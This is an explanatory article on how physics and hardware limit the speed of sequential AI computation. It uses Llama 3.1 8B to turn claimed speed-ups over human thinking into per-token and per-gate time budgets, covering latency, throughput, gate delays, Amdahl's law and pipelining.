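# How fast one chain of computation can run: limits from distance, chip area, wires and heat, and how to judge claimed AI speed-ups

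## Why one chain of computation has a speed limit

Every computation consists of small operations, some of which need the results of others. An operation that must wait for an earlier result is a sequential step, and the longest chain of such steps is the computation's critical path. The critical path sets the shortest time in which a machine can finish. Extra hardware saves time by running operations that do not depend on one another side by side. Once there is enough hardware for that, the only ways to finish sooner are to run each step faster or to find a method with fewer sequential steps.

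Large language models, the AI systems that write text, have a long critical path because they generate text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the earlier ones. A claim that an AI could think ten or even a million times faster than a person is therefore a claim about how quickly hardware can work through one long chain. Physics limits this speed on conventional chips, which use silicon transistors and metal wires.

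### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from the start of one computation to its result. Throughput is the total number of results per second across all computations running in parallel. The two are easy to confuse because both can be called "speed".

*How fast can we perform a forward pass*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a simple example of the difference between throughput and latency. A forward pass is one run through a language model, and it ordinarily yields one token, the unit of text such models produce (about three quarters of an English word). Suppose a machine runs 1,000 forward passes in parallel and each takes one second. Its latency, the time from the start of a pass to its result, is one second, even though its throughput is 1,000 passes per second, or an average of one per millisecond. If each pass needs the result of the one before, 1,000 of them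 take nearly 17 minutes.

SMU's *Computer Performance*, a set of university course slides, puts the distinction as a question about purchases: what improves if a lab fits a faster processor, and what improves if it adds a second machine? The faster processor finishes each job sooner, so it also finishes more jobs per hour. The second machine lets the lab run more jobs at once, but each job still takes as long as before. (If jobs were queuing, the queue gets shorter. The running time does not.)

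Raising a language model's throughput can make its latency worse. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates best-case speeds for an older model with 13 billion parameters on eight of Google's AI chips. With a single user, each token takes about 5 milliseconds, or 200 tokens per second. With 16 users at once, the total rises to almost 790 tokens per second, but each token takes about 20 milliseconds, so every user's text arrives at a quarter of the speed. An operator selling tokens may well prefer to serve 16 users at once, but the single-user speed is the relevant one for how fast one AI system can think. A figure in tokens per second is therefore of little use for this question unless it is given per user.

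### Transistors, gates and the clock

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. The standard kind in digital chips is the MOSFET (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor). The chip represents bits, which are ones and zeros, as high and low voltages. A few transistors wired together form a logic gate, which takes in one or more bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs a one only if both its inputs are ones. Adders and multipliers are larger circuits made of the same gates.

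A gate takes time to respond because its transistors have to switch and then charge or discharge the wire to the next gates. This time is the gate delay. In a multiplication, signals pass through many gates in a row, so the delays add up. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *3.1 Annotated Slides*, each change of voltage also uses some power, while a circuit in which no voltage is changing would ideally use none. The power used ends up as heat.

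Signals that take different routes through a circuit arrive at different times, so most chips coordinate them with a clock, a signal that alternates between high and low at a steady rate. The clock signal goes to all of the chip's registers, the small circuits that store bits between operations. A clock cycle starts at a tick, when the registers put their stored bits onto their output wires. The bits travel through wires and gates, and the gates' outputs flicker until the last signal has come through. The new values then settle at the inputs of the next registers, which capture them at the following tick.

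The slowest route between two registers sets the shortest safe clock cycle. If that route takes 800 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the clock can run at no more than 1.25 GHz, or 1.25 billion ticks per second. At a higher rate, some register would capture a value before it had settled. Designers can raise the limit by splitting a long route into stages separated by registers. A multiplication split this way needs several ticks and takes at least as long from start to finish as before, but more multiplications can be under way at once, so a higher clock rate may improve only throughput.

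All of this sits on a die, one piece of silicon cut from a larger round wafer. The usual maximum is a little over 800 square millimetres, a square roughly 28 millimetres on a side. The HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas, is at that limit, with 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres. It runs one particular language model, Llama 3.1 8B. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the model as cast into the silicon instead of running as software on a general-purpose processor. Because the same model also exists as ordinary software, it is a convenient example for estimates of speed.

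### How a language model produces text

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. It has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A token covers 3.94 characters of English text on average.

A forward pass starts from the most recent token. The model looks up the list of 4,096 numbers that represents this token and passes it to the first layer. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms the result. The first layer produces a new list of 4,096 numbers, which goes into the second layer, and so on through all 32. A final multiplication turns the last list into a score for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted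 random draw, and adds it to the text. The next pass starts from that token.

Almost all the arithmetic consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix, or table, of weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so Llama 3.1 8B needs roughly 16 billion operations per token. Most of these operations do not depend on one another, so with enough circuits they could run at the same time.

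The layers, however, must run in order. Each one works on the output of the layer before it, so adding hardware can't let it start early. Some steps within a layer must also run in order. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* counts around two matrix multiplications in a row per layer, while *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, another online post, counts at least two for the feed-forward part alone. Taking two as the minimum, one pass through Llama 3.1 8B involves at least 64 matrix multiplications one after another, each of which takes many gate delays. A chip's clock speed is therefore not the speed at which an AI thinks, because each token takes a great many clock ticks.

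Generated tokens also form a chain. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, an MIT doctoral thesis (Jin, 2026), describes this chain in terms of data dependence, which exists wherever one computation uses a value that another produces. Each forward pass uses the tokens from all earlier passes, so generating *n* tokens takes *n* passes one after another, whatever the hardware. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, therefore requires running 32,000 layers in sequence.

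Jin also argues that this order is often stricter than the content requires. In his example, a model solving a geometry problem has to identify two points and recall the distance formula, which are independent tasks. Some systems exploit this by writing independent passages in parallel, while diffusion language models fill in several tokens per pass. These methods reduce the number of steps in the chain but leave the time per step roughly unchanged, so they need to be analyzed separately.

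A language model's reading is easier to speed up than its writing. The model can process all the tokens in a prompt together, because they are available from the start, but it has to generate its response sequentially. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call these two phases prefill and decode. A model that reads a long document in a moment may still need far longer to write a page about it, so prefill speed is a poor guide to decode speed.

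### The attention cache

Each time the model produces a token, attention uses information about every earlier one. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which the model compares with later tokens, and a value, which holds the information passed to those tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change afterwards and the machine can store and reuse them. This store is the attention cache, which engineers usually call the KV cache.

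Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. According to How To Scale Your Model's chapter, the feed-forward work for *n* tokens would then grow with the square of *n*. With the cache it grows in proportion to *n*. The price is memory:

cache size = 2 × bytes per number × numbers per head × key/value heads × layers × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. Heads are units within a layer that each do their own attention calculation. Llama 3.1 8B keeps 8 sets of keys and values per layer, with 128 numbers in each key or value. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 131 kilobytes per token. The keys and values for 8,192 tokens take up a little over 1 gigabyte, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights at the same precision.

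The cache removes repeated work, but the model still generates tokens one at a time. The cache also grows as the text gets longer, and the machine has to read through it for every new token, so long texts tend to slow generation.

### What takes up the time

Four physical limits affect the speed of each step in the chain. Transistors need time to switch, and a step that passes through many gates takes many times as long. Signals also need time to travel. They cannot travel faster than light, and in on-chip wires they are much slower. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that a single clock cycle has become far too short for a signal to cross a whole chip. Billions of weights and the circuits that use them take up area, and signals have to travel farther across a larger layout. Switching also produces heat, which the chip has to shed before it gets too hot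 to work. Markov reports that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling, and that other manufacturers kept their clocks between 1 and 6 GHz.

These limits trade off against each other. Packing circuits tightly shortens the wires but concentrates the heat, and spreading them out does the reverse. If we estimated each limit separately and combined the best cases, we would describe a machine that is impossible to build.

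The limits also differ in how firm they are. Markov's survey describes many barriers that engineers got around. For example, a standard optics formula seemed to rule out printing 65-nanometre features with 193-nanometre laser light, but manufacturers went on to use that light for several smaller generations of chips. Markov also finds that limits derived from first principles, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, are mostly too loose to constrain practical computers. Useful estimates for conventional chips fall between these two kinds of limit. They assume transistors, metal wires and cooling roughly as they are today, so a different technology could change the answer.

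In practice, the largest delays often come from two further engineering constraints, reading memory and passing data between chips. On most machines the weights sit in separate memory chips, and *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) explains that the processor must reread all of them, plus the attention cache, for every step of generation. Large models also need several chips, which must exchange partial results before the next layer can begin. Ma and Patterson name memory and the delay of these links as the main bottlenecks in generating text, ahead of arithmetic. Adding chips does not always make text arrive sooner. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of dividing a model among chips. Giving each chip a different group of layers raises total output but does not make any one user's text arrive sooner. Splitting every layer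 across the chips can cut latency but is harder to do well.

Physics does not require weights to sit in a separate chip, and the HC1 builds them into the circuit. Links are a mixed case, because part of their delay is travel time, which would remain however good the engineering. Working out the physical limits before adding memory and links helps avoid mistaking features of current hardware for laws of nature.

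Judging a claimed speed-up starts with a time budget, which is the number of nanoseconds the claim leaves for each token and for each layer within it. The next step is to estimate how fast switching, distance, area and heat allow the computation to run, and then how much time memory and links add. Real machines provide a check on these estimates, because an estimated limit that an existing chip already beats is wrong. Comparing the estimates with the budget then helps show whether achieving the speed-up would require better engineering, a shorter chain of steps or a different kind of hardware.

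## Turning a claimed speed-up into a time budget

To test a claim that an AI could think a million times faster than a person, a reader has to know which part of the AI's work runs faster and which human speed it is compared with. Either choice can change the calculated speed-up by a factor of thousands or more for the same machine.

### One stream, many copies or arithmetic

Comparisons based on arithmetic give the largest speed-ups but are the least informative. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one participant compares a language model that writes 50 tokens per second with a person who types about one word per second, and estimates that the model is roughly twenty times faster. The same participant estimates that a computer multiplies 32-bit whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person. Both figures can be right, but the second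 has little bearing on how fast a model thinks, because each token takes billions of multiplications.

Large speed-up figures also come from counting copies. *What will GPT 2030 look like*, a forecast from 2023, separates the number of copies from the speed of each. It estimates that a leading language model of 2030 will process words about five times as fast as a person, and that its developer could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human-speed work in 2.4 months. Together, the copies would produce about nine million times as much as one person in the same period, but each copy would still be five times as fast. If a proof has a thousand steps and each depends on the one before, extra copies don't help, so only the speed of a single copy matters.

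### Which human speed to compare it with

People often compare a chip's clock rate with how often neurons, the brain's signalling cells, fire brief electrical pulses called spikes. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* puts the average at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, while informal sources give up to 200. A Coefficient Giving report on the brain's computing power gives an average of 0.1 to 1, mostly because spikes use energy. By one estimate it cites, an average of 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to recover after each spike, which caps its rate at somewhere between 250 and 1,000 per second.

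A 1 GHz clock is thus between a million and ten billion times as fast as a neuron, depending on whether the comparison uses the neuron's top speed or its average. Besides this wide range, the comparison has the problem that neither a clock tick nor a spike is a unit of thought. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour, from typing to memorising a deck of cards, carries about 10 bits of information per second, and that a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about the same. If one neuron's information rate matches that of a whole person's behaviour, it is a poor guide to how fast the person thinks.

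Reaction time at least measures something a person does. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 people pressed a button as soon as a target appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting monitor and mouse delays. Detecting the target took about 131 milliseconds, and much of the rest went to moving the finger. Reaction time also depends on the task, and when people had to decide which response to make, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* found averages from 476 milliseconds in the youngest group to 595 in the oldest.

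Reading and speaking are the human activities closest to what a language model does. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, below the often-quoted 300. Most people fall between 175 and 300. Reading aloud averages 183 words per minute, and Zheng and Meister give 120 for an advanced typist copying a manuscript. *What will GPT 2030 look like* uses a higher figure, 380 words per minute, for the speed of human thinking.

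Suppose a machine has a 1 GHz clock and writes 200 tokens per second for a single user, so each token takes 5 milliseconds. The table compares its clock with neurons, its time per token with reaction times, and its writing speed with the word rates.

| Human baseline | Human figure | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, average rate | 0.1–2 spikes per second | 500 million to 10 billion |
| Neuron, top rate | 250–1,000 spikes per second | 1 million to 4 million |
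| Reaction with a choice | 476–595 milliseconds | 95 to 119 |
| Typing | 120 words per minute | 75 |
| Reading aloud | 183 words per minute | 49 |
| Simple reaction | 231 milliseconds | 46 |
| Silent reading | 238 words per minute | 38 |
| Thinking, as estimated in the 2023 forecast | 380 words per minute | 24 |

The baselines taken from behaviour all give a speed-up between 24 and 119, while those taken from neurons give a million or more. Someone who claims a million-fold speed-up based on neurons may be describing a machine that writes about 40 times as fast as a person reads.

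### Five tokens per second as human speed

Silent reading is the most practical baseline, because researchers have measured it well and it converts easily into tokens. At 238 words per minute, a person reads about 4 words per second. *What will GPT 2030 look like* counts 1.33 tokens per word, which makes 5.3 tokens per second. A second route gives a similar answer. English words take up about six characters including the space, and Llama 3.1 8B's tokens average 3.94 characters, so the reader gets through about 6 tokens per second. A round 5 is close enough, and the speed-up is then simple to calculate:

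speed-up = tokens per second per user ÷ 5

One objection to using reading speed as the baseline is that models produce text, and people write more slowly than they read. Using typing speed instead would roughly double every speed-up, while using the thinking rate of 380 words per minute would cut it by more than a third. Such changes hardly matter for a claimed thousandfold speed-up, but they do for a twofold or fivefold one. In early 2023, for example, GPT-4 wrote about 370 words per minute, which was about 1.6 times human reading speed but slightly below the human thinking rate.

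A more serious weakness is that a model may need more or fewer tokens than a person for the same thought. A problem that takes a person ten minutes corresponds to 3,000 tokens at the baseline rate. A model with a nominal speed-up of 1,000 writes 5,000 tokens per second. If it needs 30,000 tokens to solve the problem, it takes 6 seconds and is only 100 times faster than the person. If it needs 300, it is 10,000 times faster. The number of tokens needed varies from task to task, and nobody can work it out from the hardware.

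Speed also doesn't measure quality. *What will GPT 2030 look like* suggests thinking of a fast model as a "sped-up worker" with an unusual mix of skills rather than a sped-up human. Smaller models tend to be faster. In the same early-2023 tests, GPT-3.5 wrote about three times as fast as GPT-4, even though it was the weaker model.

### Counting the steps in Llama 3.1 8B

Once a claim is in tokens per second, the length of the chain determines how much time each step gets:

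total time = tokens × layers × dependent stages per layer × time per stage

A stage here means one matrix multiplication, or several that can run at the same time, whose result the next stage needs.

Besides the 32 layers and the width of 4,096, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists a feed-forward width of 14,336. The feed-forward part of each layer temporarily expands the list of 4,096 numbers to this length. Each layer also has 32 attention heads, which share 8 sets of keys and values.

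As a check, these dimensions should give about 8 billion weights. The attention matrices in one layer hold about 42 million weights and the three feed-forward matrices about 176 million, or 218 million together. The 32 layers therefore hold 6.98 billion. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers and the final matrix that scores the vocabulary add about 0.52 billion each, so the model has roughly 8.03 billion weights.

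Within a layer, the work for one new token passes through six matrix stages in order:

1. Three matrices turn the incoming list into queries, keys and values. A query is a list of numbers that the model compares with the keys of earlier tokens. The three multiplications don't depend on one another, so they count as one stage.
2. The model multiplies the queries by the stored keys, which gives a score for each earlier token.
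3. It converts the scores into proportions and uses them to take a weighted sum of the stored values.
4. An output matrix combines the results from all the heads into one list of 4,096 numbers.
5. Two feed-forward matrices each expand that list to 14,336 numbers. They can run side by side.
6. A last matrix takes the combined result back down to 4,096 numbers, ready for the next layer.

Six stages in each of 32 layers make 192 stages per token. The final multiplication, which scores the vocabulary, brings the total to 193, but one extra stage is negligible here. Counting only the minimum of two stages per layer gave 64, so different authors' estimates can easily differ by a factor of three even if they assume the same chip.

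Even the count of 192 leaves out steps between the matrix stages, where the model rescales lists, converts scores to proportions and applies a simple function to each number in the feed-forward part. These steps involve little arithmetic, but later stages have to wait for them, so leaving them out makes the claimed speed-up look easier to achieve.

### The budget for each claim

At human speed, one token takes 200 milliseconds. Dividing that by the claimed speed-up gives the time per token. Dividing the result by 32 gives the time per layer, and dividing again by 6 gives the time per stage.

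| Claimed speed-up | Tokens per second | Time per token | Time per layer | Time per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200 milliseconds | 6.3 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 10 | 50 | 20 milliseconds | 630 microseconds | 100 microseconds |
| 100 | 500 | 2 milliseconds | 63 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 microseconds | 6.3 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 1,000,000 | 5 million | 200 nanoseconds | 6.3 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond |

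A million-fold speed-up leaves 200 nanoseconds per token and about 1 nanosecond per stage, which is one clock cycle at 1 GHz. In that time the machine has to deliver a list of numbers to every circuit that needs it, multiply it by as many as 117 million weights (in the fifth stage), add up the products and pass the result on. A single multiplication involves many gate delays, so this budget looks very tight even before accounting for distance and heat.

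The thousandfold budget is far looser, at about 1,000 clock cycles per stage, but ordinary hardware can still exceed it. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication. If each of the 192 stages took that long, a token would take about 860 microseconds and the speed-up would be about 230. That is enough for a hundredfold claim but not a thousandfold one. Much of the 4.5 microseconds goes on reading the chip's memory and starting each operation from software, so the delay is specific to the A100 and not a physical limit.

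Another commenter under that post reaches a similar budget without using reading speed. The commenter treats the brain as a network whose layers each take a millisecond, because neurons can fire at most about 1,000 times per second. A million-fold speed-up then leaves 1 nanosecond per layer. The close agreement between the two estimates is partly luck, since a layer of neurons is not the same as a matrix stage. Still, it suggests that the nanosecond budget doesn't depend heavily on choosing reading as the baseline.

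Larger models have longer chains, though the chain grows much more slowly than the model. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast various machines could generate text, lists 80 layers for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 and 126 for the 405-billion-weight version. The 405B model has about 50 times as many weights as the 8B model but only four times as many layers. At six stages per layer, it needs 756 stages per token, which cuts the budget for a million-fold speed-up to about a quarter of a nanosecond per stage. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, has only 61 layers, but they work differently, so the count of six stages per layer does not apply directly.

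### What more processors can shorten

Adding processors may not be enough to meet a tight time budget, because they don't speed up work that must be done in sequence. In the standard argument for this limit, the computer architect Gene Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went on managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought a dedicated system might halve that share, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even with those reductions, the whole job could run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors handled the rest.

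His paper contains no equation, but others have since turned the argument into one, known as Amdahl's law. If a proportion *P* of the running time can be spread evenly over *N* processors and the rest cannot, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *P*) + *P* ÷ *N*)

As the number of processors, *N*, grows, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *P*), where *P* is the share of the job that can run in parallel (UMSL course notes, *Moore's Law*). If that share is 95%, a hundred processors make the job about 17 times as fast, a thousand make it 19.6 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast.

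(The law assumes a job of fixed size. People with bigger machines often take on bigger jobs, where the parallel share tends to be larger, so in practice large machines do better than the formula suggests. This is no help to someone waiting for the next token of one particular text.)

In a language model, almost all the arithmetic is inside the stages and can run in parallel. A stage with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 17 million multiplications. If a multiplier circuit performs one every nanosecond, the stage takes about 17 milliseconds with a single multiplier and about 4 microseconds with 4,096 of them. With one multiplier per weight, all the multiplications finish in a nanosecond, and any further multipliers would be unused. The machine still has to add up the products and move the results, and it has to do so 192 times in a row for each token.

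Adding processors can therefore increase speed a lot before it stops helping. *What will GPT 2030 look like* gives a rule of thumb, based on cutting each matrix into smaller blocks and spreading them over more chips: an operator can replace *k*³ copies of a model with one copy that runs *k*² times as fast. For example, one copy running 25 times as fast would replace 125 copies. According to the forecast, this should work in theory for speed-ups of at least 100 times. The rule has to break down once fixed delays, such as the time to pass a result between chips, take up most of each stage, because smaller blocks don't shorten those delays.

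### Two common errors

The first error is to estimate the time by dividing a model's total operations by a chip's advertised speed. This treats every operation as if it could start immediately, so it gives only a lower bound. The length of the chain sets another lower bound, and the true time can't be less than either. For example, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion operations per token, and Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ per second. The division gives 16 microseconds per token, a speed-up of 12,500. With 100 chips it gives 160 nanoseconds, a speed-up of more than a million, and with 10,000 chips it gives 1.6 nanoseconds. The method puts no limit on how far the estimate can fall as chips are added.

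*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* warns against comparing clock rates, but its own comparison has a similar problem. It puts the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and so denies that such models think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This may be right about total capacity, but it can't be right about the speed of one stream. The post estimates that each token takes 200 multiplications in a row. Even at 1,000 tokens per second, that leaves at most 5 microseconds for each multiplication, while a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover between spikes.

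The second error is to quote throughput as speed of thought. In the earlier example of eight Google chips serving 16 users, the total of almost 790 tokens per second was nearly 160 times human speed, but each user's text arrived at only about ten times human speed. With a single user, the same machine reached 40 times human speed. An unlabelled figure is throughput if it would double when the operator bought a second identical machine and served twice as many users.

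## How fast logic circuits switch

A million-fold speed-up leaves about 1 nanosecond for each of the 192 matrix stages that Llama 3.1 8B needs to produce one token. To see whether transistors alone could switch fast enough, suppose that signals crossed any distance instantly and that heat did no harm. The time per stage would then be the delay of one gate multiplied by the number of gates a signal passes through in a row. This is a minimum, because wires and heat slow real chips.

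### The delay of one gate

A gate takes longer to switch when it has more gates to drive, so a delay figure means little unless the load is stated. As a standard, engineers use the delay of an inverter (a gate that turns a one into a zero and a zero into a one) driving four identical inverters. This is called the fan-out-of-4 delay, or FO4.

The FO4 is useful because a circuit's delay in FO4 hardly changes from one manufacturing process to the next, even though its delay in picoseconds does. *COMPOSE* (Juneja, Harish and Ranjan, 2026) compares layouts of the same processor design in a 40-nanometre and a 12-nanometre process. (The nanometre figures are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller ones are newer.) One FO4 fell from 10.9 to 3.24 picoseconds, but the delays of the design's operations in FO4 agreed to within 13%.

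Other estimates for similar processes are higher. *Development of a Predictive Process Design kit for 15-nm FinFETs* (2020) gives simulated values of about 4 picoseconds, while Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, use 6.12 picoseconds for a 16-nanometre process. The result depends on the voltage, the temperature and the type of transistor, so a twofold spread isn't surprising. For a rough estimate, 5 picoseconds is reasonable. The figure is probably similar for newer processes, because transistors have kept shrinking without getting faster, as Constantin notes in *The Transistor Cliff*.

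If one FO4 delay is 5 picoseconds, a 1 GHz clock cycle has room for 200 of them. A desktop processor running at 6 GHz has a cycle of 167 picoseconds, or about 33 FO4 delays. Some older designs had even fewer FO4 delays per cycle, about 13 in IBM's Power6 and 16 in Intel's Pentium 4. Registers and wires take up part of each cycle, which leaves less time for logic.

### A dot product of 4,096 terms

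Each output of a matrix stage is a dot product, which the circuit calculates by multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. With a multiplier for every weight, a chip could calculate all of a stage's dot products at once, so the stage would take as long as a single dot product. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typical dot product has 4,096 terms.

Suppose all the numbers are 4-bit whole numbers, which is low precision even for a language model. The signal then goes through three steps.

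1. **Distribution.** Every input number has to reach many multipliers. In the fifth stage of each layer, where two matrices expand the list to 14,336 numbers each, it has to reach 28,672 of them. One gate drives four, those drive sixteen, and so on, so eight levels of amplifiers are enough. That takes about 8 FO4.
2. **Multiplication.** Multiplying one bit by another takes a single gate, as in the circuit model of *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing* (2024). Two 4-bit numbers give sixteen such products, which the circuit adds up in four shifted rows, as in long multiplication on paper. About 20 FO4 should be enough.
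3. **Addition.** The circuit adds the 4,096 products in pairs, which leaves 2,048 sums, then 1,024, and so on. Since 2¹² is 4,096, this takes 12 levels.

The additions take the most time, mainly because of carries. The simplest adder is a row of full adders, small circuits that each add two bits and a carry and pass a new carry to the next. The numbers also get one bit longer at each level of the tree. *SRAM Based Digital Custom Compute Engine for Improved Area Efficiency* (2026) describes a four-level tree with 8-bit adders at the first level, then 9, 10 and 11 bits. With 12 levels, the adders grow to 19 bits and the final sum has 20.

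If every adder waited for the one before it to finish completely, the signal would pass through 8 + 9 + … + 19 = 162 full adders. At roughly 3 FO4 each, that is about 2.4 nanoseconds, well over the budget. Fortunately the lowest bits of each sum come out first, and the next level can start on them at once. Each level after the first then adds only two full-adder delays, one for the level itself and one for the extra bit. The total is 8 + 2 × 11 = 30 full adders, or 90 FO4. (The *SRAM* paper counts a single full-adder delay per level, which seems too low because it leaves out the time for carries to travel along an adder.)

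The whole dot product takes about 120 FO4, or 600 picoseconds at 5 picoseconds per FO4. The lowest and highest FO4 values above give a range of 390 to 730 picoseconds. With 8-bit numbers, the multiplication takes perhaps 40 FO4 and the additions 114, which brings the total to about 810 picoseconds. Adders that work out carries in advance could shorten this somewhat. So the logic of one stage fits into 1 nanosecond, but with little time to spare.

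In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips describes the multiply-accumulate unit as the slowest step and allows one clock tick for it. This unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. At the 10 GHz the engineer considers, a tick is 100 picoseconds. That is about right for a 4-bit multiplication, but adding thousands of products takes more than four times as long as the multiplications that produce them.

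### Two checks against circuit designs

Arithmetic is slower in number formats with a wider range than in whole numbers. *PDPU* (Li, Fang and Wang, 2023) describes a dot-product circuit for posits, which store a scale factor with each number, much as floating-point formats do. The circuit has to decode the numbers, line them up by scale before adding them, and round and re-encode the result. Design software estimated its delay in a 28-nanometre process at 1.60 nanoseconds for 4 terms and 1.69 for 8.

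Doubling the number of terms thus adds only 0.09 nanoseconds, which supports the idea that long dot products take little more time than short ones. But even the short ones are slow. If each of nine more doublings added the same amount, a dot product of 4,096 terms would take 2.5 nanoseconds. Gates twice as fast would cut that to 1.25 nanoseconds, still over the budget. A million-fold speed-up therefore seems to need simple, low-precision numbers as well as fast gates.

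Fieldhouse and Tang's design is a more worrying check. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and laid it out entirely as logic gates, with no clock between input and output. The network has 18 layers of 4,000 gates, followed by a tree of adders that counts the votes for each digit. Counted as above, the longest path should be around 90 FO4. In their simulation of the finished layout in a 130-nanometre process it was 689 FO4, or 23.9 nanoseconds. (A table in the same paper has 15 nanoseconds, which would still be over 400 FO4.)

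The gap is probably there because the network's random connections make many wires run a long way across the layout, and because Fieldhouse and Tang used only gates with low driving strength. A team designing for speed would do better, but a finished circuit can still easily take several times as long as you would estimate by counting its gates.

### From one stage to a whole layer

A layer has six matrix stages, whose dot products differ in length. Comparing a query with a key means adding 128 terms, which takes 7 levels of addition. The weighted sum of the values has one term per earlier token, so a text of 8,192 tokens needs 13 levels. The last feed-forward stage has 14,336 terms and needs 14. The six stages average close to 12 levels, so 120 FO4 per stage is a reasonable estimate for the whole layer.

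The steps between the matrix stages add to this. Normalisation, one of these steps, rescales a list so that its numbers have a standard typical size. Llama's version squares all 4,096 numbers, adds up the squares, and multiplies each number by a factor calculated from the sum. Adding up the squares takes about as long as a dot product, but it need not delay the matrix multiplication that follows, because scaling a list before the multiplication gives the same result as scaling it afterwards. The circuit can start multiplying straight away, calculate the factor in parallel, and apply it at the end. This is harder at very low precision, because numbers that haven't been rescaled may not fit the format. The square root and final scaling still take perhaps 100 FO4 each time, and each layer normalises twice.

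Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions, is slower. The circuit finds the largest score, subtracts it from every score so that the next step doesn't produce huge numbers, and raises *e* to the power of each result. It then divides each of these powers by their total. Finding the largest of 8,192 scores takes 13 rounds of comparisons. The circuit can postpone the division until after the weighted sum of the values, which lets it calculate the total and the weighted sum at the same time. All this might take 300 FO4.

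| Part of a layer | Gate delays (FO4) | Time at 5 picoseconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Six matrix stages | 720 | 3.6 nanoseconds |
| Two normalisations | 200 | 1.0 nanosecond |
| Softmax | 300 | 1.5 nanoseconds |
| Feed-forward function and other small steps | 100 | 0.5 nanoseconds |
| Total | 1,320 | 6.6 nanoseconds |

The figures for the steps between matrix stages are rougher than the rest, and a good designer might halve them. The total is still very close to 6.3 nanoseconds per layer, the limit for a million-fold speed-up. Over 32 layers, the total is about 210 nanoseconds per token, or 4.7 million tokens per second, which is roughly 950,000 times human speed. Across the range of FO4 values, the speed-up varies from about 770,000 to 1.5 million times.

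If a finished chip fell short of the speed predicted from its gate count by the same factor as Fieldhouse and Tang's layout, the speed-up would drop to around 130,000. Gate delay would still easily allow a thousandfold speed-up, which leaves 6.3 microseconds per layer, about a thousand times what the gates need. Gate delay therefore starts to matter only for claimed speed-ups of 100,000 times or more.

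### Why a higher clock may give a later answer

The dot-product circuit above works without a clock, and its result settles about 600 picoseconds after the numbers go in. Most chips would instead use pipelining, which splits a long route into stages separated by registers. Pipelining raises the clock rate and the throughput, but each result arrives later.

Li and colleagues tested this on their circuit for 8 terms. The undivided circuit takes 1.69 nanoseconds to produce a result. Split into six stages, the slowest of which takes 0.37 nanoseconds, it can run at 2.7 GHz and produce about 4.6 times as many results per second. But each result then takes six stages of 0.37 nanoseconds, or 2.2 nanoseconds, which is about 30% longer. Some of the extra time goes to the registers, and some is spent waiting, because every stage gets as much time as the slowest one needs.

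Pipelining only slows down a single stream of text, because the next token can't enter the pipeline until the current one has come out. Most of the stages sit idle unless the operator fills them with other users' work.

The same trade-off appears in a circuit for sorting particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. *Nanosecond hardware regression trees in FPGA at the LHC* (2024) compares two ways of adding up the scores from decision trees. An adder without internal registers always takes 2 clock ticks, while a pipelined adder takes 2 plus the number of levels in the adder, or 9 ticks for 100 trees. The paper recommends the unpipelined adder wherever the signals can settle in time, and the pipelined one only when the sum is too large for them to do so.

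Juneja and colleagues went further and removed registers from an existing design. Their chip is a grid of small arithmetic units, each of which normally performs one operation per clock tick. A multiplication may need nearly the whole tick, but comparing two bits needs only a fraction of it, and the rest of the tick is wasted. Their software finds chains of quick operations and runs each chain within a single tick. In one example, this cut a calculation from six ticks to three. On average, the method halved the time from input to output, and the chip did best at clock rates well below its maximum.

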